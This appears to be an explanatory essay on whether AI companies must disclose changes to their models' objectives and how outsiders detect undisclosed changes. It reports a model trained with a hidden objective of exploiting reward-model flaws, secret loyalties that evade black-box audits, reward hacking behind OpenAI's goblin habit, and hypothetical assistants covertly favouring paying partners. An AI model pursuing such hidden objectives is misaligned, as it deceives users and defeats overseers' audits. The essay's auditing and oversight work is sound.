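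Still, a hospital that warned patients about the free chatbot, or a journalist comparing versions, could find the update, its date and its measured drawbacks on the first day. Reading several of these reports in sequence is more informative. The October 7 version had itself scored lower than its predecessor, 0.734 against 0.927, on a test of whether a model lets teenagers become emotionally dependent on it, according to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026). A company could make each update look acceptable against the previous one while the total decline grew, so an addendum should also compare the new model with one from a year earlier.

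In September 2025 OpenAI began sending sensitive messages to a model other than the one the user had chosen. It had announced on September 2 that it would soon route conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which spends longer on its answer, but it gave no start date. Later that month, people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that some replies sounded like GPT-5 and began comparing examples online. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained on X that OpenAI was testing a safety router that worked message by message, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

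OpenAI had a respectable reason for the change, which wasn't a complete secret after the September 2 announcement. But users couldn't tell from a general announcement whether the change had reached their own conversations. Subscribers who had paid to choose a model had to notice a difference in tone before they knew to ask. A small label naming the model that answered would have avoided two possible objections to disclosure, that an alert saying "we think you are in distress" could upset someone or teach people how to avoid the filter.

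OpenAI was also late to formally document its related work. On October 3, 2025, the company updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%, but it did not come out until October 27. Companies should disclose even improvements promptly, because a researcher who tested ChatGPT that month could otherwise have mixed results from two models.

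### What European law requires

The EU AI Act is the only law discussed here that explicitly requires developers to document what a model optimises for. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists its contents, which include the main design choices, the reasons for them and "what the model is designed to optimise for". If national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, request the documentation, the developer must provide it. Officials must protect any trade secrets in it.

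Neither the public nor business customers have a right to see this documentation. Companies that build products on a model get a shorter set of documents under Annex XII, which leaves out the item on optimisation. The Annex XI duty applies to the model's developer, so it does not cover a system prompt that a shop writes for its own chatbot.

Developers of the most powerful models have further duties, which they can meet by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each such model by the time they release it. The report must include the system prompt and explain the principles the model should follow, how it ranks conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. Of the documents produced under these laws, this report is the most useful to a regulator trying to identify a model's objectives.

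The duty to update the report is narrower. A signatory must revise it when something materially undermines the case that the model's "systemic risks" are acceptable, and must do so before release if the signatory's own deliberate change undermines that case. The Code also requires regular updates for a company's most capable models, generally every six months. But systemic risks are large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, and an instruction to favour a hotel chain would not change any of these risks. Signatories publish a summary of the report only if other people need it to assess or reduce systemic risks.

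Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to requiring companies to disclose a system's objectives in terms ordinary people can read. A platform that recommends content must state in its terms and conditions the main criteria it uses and why some matter more than others. Article 14 requires the platform to tell users about significant changes to those terms. Together, these articles would oblige a social network to announce that it now ranks posts mainly by how long people look at them. They apply to services that spread users' content to the public, such as X or TikTok. A chatbot that answers one person in private generally falls outside Article 27, even if it often recommends products.

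The EU's Digital Content Directive, a consumer law from 2019, may also apply to chatbots. Article 19 covers digital services supplied in exchange for money or, in many cases, personal data. If a company modifies such a service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract, it must tell the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse for the consumer, the company must also give reasonable advance notice and let the consumer leave without charge. The GPT-6 Luna update could plausibly make the service that much worse for someone who relies on it for health questions. However, the directive's drafters were not thinking of reward signals, and a court would have to decide when a change in a model's behaviour counts as a modification of the service.

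### What American and Chinese law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with catastrophic risk. When developers of the largest models release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, they must publish a transparency report that covers, among other things, the model's intended uses and restrictions on its use. Developers with more than $500m in annual revenue must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and publish a framework explaining how they manage those risks. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days, but they can change a model's objectives without giving a reason.

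Companies can use one document for several of these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's published framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. These limits explain why Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, complained to Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like the wiki incident. The EU Code has its own reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but according to The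 Next Web, the incident did not clearly fit either category.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, but it has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (72 hours) and higher penalties for repeated violations.

The federal government imposes a different requirement as a customer. A July 2025 executive order tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Vendors can show that they comply by disclosing a system prompt, specification or test results. Under guidance from the White House budget office that December, agencies ask vendors for at least an acceptable-use policy, a model or system card, resources for users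 and a way to report bad answers. Agencies that want to examine a model more closely can also request system prompts and details of training. An agency that buys a chatbot instructed to protect its owner's reputation could therefore obtain the instruction, but the public would not necessarily learn of it.

China's rules include an explicit duty to report changes. Providers of recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion must file details with the Cyberspace Administration within ten working days of starting the service. If the filed information changes, they must update it within ten working days of the change. Rules from 2023 extend these requirements to public generative AI services. The public register includes a short description of how each algorithm works and what it is for. A description such as "generates answers to users' questions" would remain accurate after the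 provider added the hotel instruction, so the provider might have nothing to update.

The most general of these rules is Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits statements and omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It has no filing deadlines, and it applies to small deployers as well as to OpenAI. In January 2026, OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. If it secretly let an advertiser influence them, that promise would make a deception case against it much easier.

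The FTC has more difficulty challenging a company's silence than its misleading statements. In its 1984 *International Harvester* decision, the FTC said that half-truths can be deceptive but that saying nothing about a subject generally isn't. Silence may still be unfair, but the FTC must then show that it causes substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. A company that publishes a detailed specification therefore takes on more legal risk than one that publishes nothing, which is the opposite of what a regulator should want.

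The FTC can also collect information without accusing anyone. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how their companion chatbots make money from user engagement and how they test for harm. Reuters reported on September 30, 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed a wider inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Such an inquiry can obtain the launch criteria and internal targets that reveal a motive. It doesn't establish that any company broke the law, and what the companies hand over usually stays confidential.

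| Rule | Who must be told | What | When | Does the public see it? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | AI Office or national authority | Design choices, including what the model optimises for | On request; kept up to date | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, model report | AI Office | Intended behaviour, system prompt, systemic risks | By release; again after changes that undermine the risk assessment | Sometimes a summary | None of its own; the AI Act's fines apply to the underlying duties |
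| Digital Services Act, Articles 14 and 27 | Users of online platforms | Main criteria for recommendations | In the terms; notice of significant changes | Yes | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Digital Content Directive, Article 19 | The consumer | Modifications of the service | Reasonably in advance if more than slightly harmful | Not necessarily | Consumer may end the contract; national penalties vary |
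| California SB 53 | The public; the state for incidents | Intended uses, catastrophic-risk summaries, safety framework | At release of a new or substantially modified model; incidents within 15 days | Yes, with redactions; incident reports are confidential | Up to $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | The public; the state for incidents | Similar to California | Incidents within 72 hours | Partly | Up to $1m, then up to $3m for later violations |
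| US federal purchasing rules | The agency buying the model | Model card, use policy; sometimes system prompts | During purchase and under the contract | Not necessarily | Loss of the contract, with the vendor paying the cost of removal |
| China's algorithm filing | Cyberspace Administration | Type of algorithm, self-assessment, purpose | Within ten working days of launch or of a change to the filing | A short description | Warning, suspension, fines of 10,000–100,000 yuan |
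| FTC Act, Section 5 | Consumers, where silence would mislead | Facts that matter to their decisions | Before they are misled | Usually, if a disclosure is needed | Court or agency orders; over $50,000 per violation of an order |

None of these rules requires a company to tell the public every time it changes an AI system's objective. The Digital Services Act comes closest for recommendation feeds, and the Digital Content Directive may give individual European consumers a right to notice of some changes to a chatbot. China requires companies to update a filing, but the filing is too general to capture most changes. The EU AI Act requires the right information, but only the company and the authorities see it.

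The law would also have required little of OpenAI in its two cases. Even if GPT-6 Luna's October update counted as a substantial modification in California, SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to publish the health scores. The September 2025 router changed which model replied to people in distress, and none of the laws written for AI requires public notice of such a change. Many of the penalties also look small compared with the $24m gain, an invented but modest figure, used earlier to calculate when concealment pays. At $1m per violation, a company certain of getting caught would still profit unless the state could count many violations.

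### Telling investors

Public companies already have to tell investors about important events, sometimes within days. *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) proposes using that system for AI. It lists major outages, systemic model failures and "impactful changes to safety guardrails" among the incidents that companies should have to report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It also proposes closing the exemptions that let companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise large sums privately without filing public accounts.

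This proposal is appealing because auditors, courts and lawyers already know how to use the investor disclosure system, and false filings carry serious penalties. But investors and users want different things. Companies usually have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. A hidden change that earns $2m a month would be negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, even if it left each user worse off. Investor disclosure would work better for changes large enough to bring lawsuits or drive away customers.

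### The duty of loyalty

The law of agency requires someone who agrees to act on another's behalf, such as an estate agent or a stockbroker, to be loyal to that person, called the principal. The agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job, and can't use the position to obtain a private benefit. The principal therefore does not have to list every form of cheating in advance.

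Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, charges the principal $10,000 and keeps the difference. The principal receives the widgets at the agreed price, but the agent has still breached the duty.

In their AI version, a user asks a shopping assistant to buy an item for less than $500. The assistant finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys it at $450 because the company that runs the assistant has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would violate the duty of loyalty. The user may never find out, because the purchase met her instructions and she never saw the cheaper offer. Over a million such purchases, users would overpay by $25m, and none of them would have an obvious reason to complain.

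Riedl and Desai distinguish this case, in which the assistant understands the user, from the usual alignment worry about a machine that misunderstands its user or helps a malicious one. They argue that developers, who train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, should also train shopping agents to be loyal to the user.

On this argument, a secret instruction to favour a partner would be a breach as soon as the assistant acted on it, even if the price was no higher. The deployer could usually fix this by telling the user. American agency law lets a principal consent to a conflict of interest if the agent acts in good faith and discloses the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. A line on page 30 of the terms saying "We may receive payments from partners" would be a poor substitute for telling the user "this seller pays us, and another offers the item for $25 less".

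Software cannot legally be an agent in this sense. Agency requires both sides to consent, and a program cannot consent or pay damages, as Riedl and Desai acknowledge. A court would therefore have to place the duty on the company that deploys the assistant. The company could reply that it only sells software, or that it is like a shop whose staff recommend what the shop wants to sell. That reply seems reasonable for a chatbot on a hotel chain's own website. It is much weaker for an assistant that the company advertises as acting for the user, and weaker still if the user has given it her credit card.

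For now, the duty is better used as a test than treated as already binding on companies. Someone reviewing a prompt can ask whether a human agent could follow the same instruction without telling the client. Legislators could make the duty binding on any company that offers an AI system with authority to spend a user's money.

### Whether companies should have to publish objectives

In October 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, called on developers of the most advanced models to disclose the goals or specifications they train their models to follow. Their TIME article, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, also made three other proposals, which covered new capabilities, safety assessments and whistleblower protection.

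Publication helps even people who will never read the specification. A journalist can compare it with the chatbot's behaviour, an employee who sees a contradictory reward signal can cite it, and the FTC can enforce it. Perhaps most usefully for directors, publication forces a company to decide what it is willing to defend in public. A manager who would easily approve "increase sponsored bookings" on an internal form would have more trouble telling travellers publicly that the assistant favours hotels that pay.

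Developers can object that they spent years and a great deal of money perfecting their reward signals and prompts, and that publication hands this work to competitors. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) acknowledge in *AI Governance through Markets* that fuller disclosure improves scrutiny but may expose proprietary technology, and they suggest independent audits as a compromise. SB 53 offers another compromise by letting companies remove trade secrets from published documents if they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

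These compromises are reasonable for training methods but dangerous for the objective itself, because a company could also withhold a payment from a hotel chain as commercially sensitive. A better standard would let a company keep secret how it trains a model to recommend hotels but require it to state whose interests the recommendations serve. OpenAI's published rule against pursuing revenue makes this kind of disclosure in a few words, without revealing anything a competitor could copy.

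Gaming is a more serious problem in some areas. If a shopping assistant's exact ranking formula were public, sellers would redesign their pages to score well on it, as they have for search engines for decades. People trying to extract instructions for a biological weapon would benefit from knowing what triggers a filter. A company can avoid most of this by publishing the aim and withholding the thresholds. If a company says "We recommend the cheapest product that meets your requirements", sellers can do little to game the ranking except lower their prices. Secrecy also provides less protection than it seems, because determined users can often extract a system prompt or work out a rule by trial and error.

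Guha, Lawrence and colleagues are more sceptical of disclosure in general. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), they warn that it may demand information nobody can collect, that agencies need expertise to verify what companies tell them, and that the requirements can be self-defeating or fall too heavily on the companies they regulate. All three concerns apply to objectives. No developer can fully state what a model has learned to pursue, so a law can sensibly require developers to disclose only what they trained and instructed the model to do. A false specification might also be worse than none, since readers would trust it, which is a reason to combine publication with testing and audits, including those some laws already require.

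Sending a notice for every change would burden readers as well as companies. A company that changes its prompts five times a week would send 260 notices a year, and few people would read them. The company could also bury an important change among notices about corrected dates and still claim to have disclosed everything.

Different audiences can get different amounts of detail. The company can put every change in a dated public log that researchers' software can read, replacing confidential parts with a fingerprint of the text so that an auditor can check them later. It would notify users directly only when somebody who relied on the old behaviour might reasonably act differently if they knew about the change. By that standard, a corrected date belongs only in the log. The GPT-6 Luna update would merit a short message to free users, because some of them ask it about their health, and OpenAI's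 router would merit a label on each affected answer. The hotel instruction would have to appear beside the recommendation, before the traveller books.

Emergency changes need an exception, because a company shouldn't have to disclose a security hole before closing it. A fixed deadline for disclosing the change afterward, such as 30 days, would stop the exception from becoming permanent.

Large customers can already get much of this by contract. A bank could require its vendor to give 30 days' notice before changing the model or any instruction placed above the bank's system prompt. The contract could also require the vendor to provide test results for both versions and let the bank stay on the old one while its own staff run their checks.

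## Finding a change that was not disclosed

A bank whose contract requires 30 days' notice of changes still needs a way to detect a change the vendor didn't disclose. Journalists and regulators face the same problem with companies that never promised notice. They can test a system's answers from outside, examine the model and its training from inside, or obtain the company's records, and each method can establish different things.

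| Method | Access needed | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions, compared over time | An ordinary account | The system's answers changed | The cause, and whether anyone wanted the change |
| Comparison with a reference copy | An account and a genuine copy of the model | The provider's answers differ from the genuine model's | Whether the provider swapped, compressed or misconfigured the model |
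| Alignment audit | Weights, training data and reward signals | The model pursues an objective that its developer never stated | Whether someone put it there on purpose |
| Records and witnesses | Documents, legal powers or willing employees | Who decided, what they knew and why | How much the decision changed the answers |

### Repeated questions

Suppose a consumer group suspects that a travel chatbot has started to favour one hotel chain. The group writes a fixed set of prompts, sends them many times because the chatbot's answers to the same question can vary, and counts how often it recommends the chain. Some weeks later, the group repeats the test with the same wording, settings and type of account.

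In the first round the chatbot recommends the chain in 20% of 1,000 answers, and in the second round in 24% of 1,000 (the figures are invented). The standard test divides this difference by the variation that chance would normally produce:

$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of answers, and $p$ is the share in both rounds combined, 22%. This makes $z$ 0.04/0.0185, or about 2.2. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. By convention, a probability under 5% (a $z$ above about 1.96) counts as evidence of a change.

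With 200 answers in each round, the same percentages give a $z$ of about 1.0. Chance would produce such a gap a third of the time, so the result doesn't show whether the chatbot changed. If the true rate rose from 20% to 24%, a test with 200 answers per round would detect the rise only about 16% of the time. With 1,000 answers the figure is 58%, and the group would need about 1,700 to reach 80%. When a vendor reports "no significant change", a customer should ask how small a change the vendor's test could have detected.

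Testing many topics raises the risk of false alarms. If the group checks 50 topics at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it should expect about 2.5 false alarms and has a 92% chance of at least one. It can compensate by dividing the 5% by 50, but $z$ then has to exceed about 3.3. The result of 2.2 would no longer be significant, and a four-point gap would need about 2,300 answers per round to reach the threshold. The group can collect fewer answers by treating the first alarms as leads and retesting only those topics with new data.

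The group also has to rule out innocent explanations. If the hotel chain has just cut its prices, an unbiased chatbot should recommend it more often. Asking several competing chatbots the same questions in the same weeks would help, because a price cut should affect all of them. Nobody can collect last month's answers now, so anyone who might need to prove a change has to start saving answers before they suspect one.

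### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a well-known early study, shows how much the result of comparing two versions of a model depends on the choice of questions. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered through its API. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at saying whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). Many users took this as confirmation of their suspicion that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse.

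All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. On their reading, GPT-4 had switched its guess and had lost no ability. They also objected to the coding test because it failed answers that included text around the code and never checked whether the code was correct.

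Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's score of 84% is hard to reconcile with the claim that the March version was only guessing. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, but the revised test included even numbers and multiples of five, which are easy to recognise as composite. The length of GPT-4's answers in the revised paper is a better clue to what happened. The average fell from 638 characters to about four because the June version skipped the step-by-step reasoning that the prompt asked for.

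For a customer whose software depended on that reasoning, the result could be as bad as a loss of ability. But the study contained no evidence about motive, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors weren't alleging deliberate degradation. OpenAI had also disclosed the update by labelling the two versions by date, but not the effects that the researchers measured.

Some API names give customers less warning of a change, because the provider can move the name to an updated model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. According to the paper, none of the earlier studies it reviews reports the smallest change that the study could have detected. Chen and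 colleagues did at least measure how often one version's answers differed when they repeated a question, and got 2.8% and 7.0%. A difference between two versions is weak evidence of a change unless it is clearly larger than those rates.

### Whether a provider runs the model it names

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and many companies rent out access to them. A customer can't see whether a provider is running the full model or a compressed one that costs less. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check. They collect answers from the provider and from a copy of the published model, then measure whether answers from different sources resemble each other as closely as answers from the same source do:

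$$\text{MMD} = E[k(a,a')] + E[k(b,b')] - 2E[k(a,b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are two answers from the published model, $b$ and $b'$ are two from the provider, and $k$ is the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. If the provider runs the published model, the result should be close to zero. To test whether a higher value is due to chance, an auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much.

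In simulations with about ten answers to each prompt, the test detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 services from nine providers in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the models Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. All of Perplexity's services failed, and one differed from the published Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. Only two of the nine providers disclosed using techniques that change the answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers, whose services all passed. The researchers disclosed the connection and said the company had not seen the results before publication.

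They also found that the test could detect extra training on computer code even when every test prompt was about Wikipedia articles. Outsiders may therefore be able to tell that a company has retrained its model without guessing the subject of the change. The test is less useful for detecting a router or filter that acts only on certain messages, such as the one OpenAI introduced for users in distress.

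A dishonest provider could try to recognise test questions and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a method that avoids recognisable patterns of questions. But the method needs an authentic copy of the model for comparison, which customers of closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude don't have.

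Researchers can compare a reseller's answers with those of the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested "shadow APIs" this way. These are unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. At one of them, the answers sold as coming from GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 were statistically distinguishable from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that a service that passes may still not provide the model it advertises, because the test covers only the questions the researchers asked.

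### Hourly monitoring

Running the test from *Model Equality Testing* every hour would cost about $146 a year for one service at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced this to 14 cents. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and some services report the highest of these. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the reported probabilities. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so they compared the average over 24 hourly requests with that over the next 24.

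To test how sensitive such methods are, they built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model, some barely different from the original. Their method detected changes as small as a single step of further training.

They then monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months in 2025 and identified 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, whose users might expect the most stability. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services, but they monitored only OpenAI's API, and ChatGPT's prompts, routers and settings can change while the API stays the same.

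The researchers asked some of the providers about the earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A customer can therefore learn roughly when a service changed without learning what the provider did. The method can't distinguish new training from new hardware. In one case the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, which was probably a superficial change in how the software splits text.

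Providers can also make monitoring more expensive. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI started requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. OpenAI may have had other reasons for this, and it did not impose the minimum on its own API.

Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter reported probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, solved this by looking for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first. Each token has a score, and a setting called temperature ($T$) determines how strongly the model favours the higher score. If one token leads another by $d$ and no others are close, the model chooses the leader with probability

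$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.01, two tied tokens each come up half the time. If a tiny change to the model gives one of them a lead of 0.02, it comes up 88% of the time. If that token had already been ahead by 1, the same change would have made no visible difference, because the model would already have chosen it practically every time. The researchers find the tied prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that get different replies. For most commercial services, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They ran the method on 131 services. It costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

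Cheap monitoring would also help companies detect faults in their own systems. Chauvin and colleagues note that in 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before the company detected the problem. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model.

### Grok's political answers

All these methods can show that a service changed, but a user of Grok would also want to know in which direction. The New York Times tested this in 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They attached system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, to compare the effects of the prompts separately from other changes to the product.

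By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData, 2025). heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* describes the same split. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok replied under the May 16 prompt that it couldn't answer without neutral statistics. Under the July 6 prompt, in which xAI told it to give "politically incorrect" answers, it blamed the left for more incidents.

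The headline finding of a shift to the right could be due to chance. If 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left (the reports don't give exact counts), tossing a coin for each of the 36 answers would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. There is better evidence that changing the prompt moved answers on particular subjects, in both directions. A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave more neutral answers to the same questions. This also suggests that the prompts were the cause.

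The reconstruction could only be as accurate as the prompts the reporters had. xAI's published history omitted some of the July instructions, so a reporter using it would have recreated a version of Grok that the public never saw. Running a newer model with an old prompt also doesn't restore the old model's training.

Musk also gave public evidence of intent. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he posted that he would "fix that by morning", according to WBUR (2025). Grok later answered that the greatest threat was low fertility rates, in line with Musk's own views. Few owners announce such a change in advance, and without the post an outsider would have known only that the answer had changed.

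### Changes that the companies missed

Developers have the code, the logs and far more of the system's answers than any outsider, but they can still miss a change. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of how it had missed one.

Anthropic explained on April 23 why its tests had missed the problems with Claude Code. Many of its staff were using a version for testing new features instead of the one customers had. The bug in long-idle sessions passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of tests. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions, so staff missed it even when they tried the public version.

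The instruction to keep answers short caused a 3% drop, which staff found only when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time. A drop this small is easy to miss. If a model's success rate fell from 70% to 67% (invented figures), the company would need about 1,800 attempts with each version for the difference to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Anthropic said customers had made it possible to identify the faults. Some had sent feedback through the program, and others had posted examples that staff could reproduce. InfoQ (2026) describes a more systematic effort by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls, which are steps such as opening or editing a file. The saved sessions let her measure a change that other customers could only describe from memory. She found that the model had shifted from researching the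 code first to editing it first, and that it was reasoning less deeply. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything she reported, but many of the symptoms match.

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually. It also reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, with more of the surrounding code for context. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The result is promising, but Anthropic already knew the bug was there and didn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

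OpenAI's problem lasted longer and was closer to a hidden objective. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 29, 2026) explains why the company's models started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their answers. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI measured this because a safety researcher had noticed the word and asked colleagues to include it in a check of the model's verbal habits. The numbers didn't seem alarming at the time.

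Staff investigated again after GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often. They found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The word was therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest. Staff then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creature words.

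OpenAI had applied that reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to ordinary conversations, likely in part because the company used its models' answers to train later ones. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before staff found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered the training data and added an instruction against goblins to Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the researcher Ethan Mollick commented on the instruction the day before OpenAI explained it. He guessed correctly that the model would mention goblins a lot without the instruction, but he had no way to trace the habit to a reward signal.

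Nobody at OpenAI had wanted this, and an unneeded mention of goblins does little harm. But if a company rewarded a shopping assistant for mentioning a sponsor, the preference could spread to its other products in the same way. An outsider who didn't know which word to look for would struggle to find it. If "goblin" had originally appeared in one answer in 10,000 (another invented figure), an outsider would need about 47,000 answers from each period for a 175% rise to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Checking 20,000 words at the 5% level would also produce about 1,000 false alarms.

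### Alignment audits

OpenAI found the cause of the goblins because its staff could examine the reward signal. Outside auditors would need similar access to do a thorough alignment audit, an investigation of whether a model pursues objectives other than its stated ones.

Anthropic tested such audits in a blind game in 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams, who knew neither the objective nor how the model had been trained, to investigate it. To create the objective, the researchers first trained the model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, such as a tendency to score recipes higher if they contained chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also began to exploit flaws it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

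Three of the teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages through an API, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Asking the model about its objective doesn't seem to work. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that direct questioning in that research had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions. In the paper's own tests, auditors working from outside the model mostly missed a narrow secret loyalty when they did not know whom it favoured.

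A test with four teams and one planted objective is too small to estimate how often a real audit would succeed. The teams also knew they were in an auditing game, whereas a real auditor may be looking for something that isn't there. Still, the results are a good reason to refuse an audit contract that only lets the auditor chat with the model.

A clean result is worth only as much as the audit's chance of catching a real problem. Suppose a regulator thinks 5% of models have a hidden objective, and an audit catches a share $d$ of them without ever raising a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model still has one is

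$$\frac{0.05(1-d)}{0.05(1-d) + 0.95}$$

This is about 2% for an audit that catches 60% of hidden objectives, and 4.5% for one that catches 10%, which is barely better than no audit. Nobody knows $d$ for commercial models. Whoever hires the auditors can roughly estimate it by having someone else plant objectives in similar models and counting how many the auditors find.

Auditors could also adapt OpenAI's search for goblins. To check for a hidden preference for one hotel chain, they could take 1,000 travel answers that mention the chain, copy each one with a comparable rival's name in its place, and score both sets with the reward signal. If the chain consistently gets higher scores, the company is training the model to favour it, even if the model's answers haven't changed yet. The method works only if the company hands over every reward signal it uses, and it would miss a preference from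 the training examples or the system prompt.

### Proving intent

An auditor who finds such a reward has not shown that anyone intended it. A reward designed to favour a sponsor could produce the same scores and answers as one that favours the sponsor by accident, the way OpenAI's favoured goblins. Tests of Claude's answers could not confirm or refute what Anthropic wrote in its account of the Claude Code problems: "We never intentionally degrade our models."

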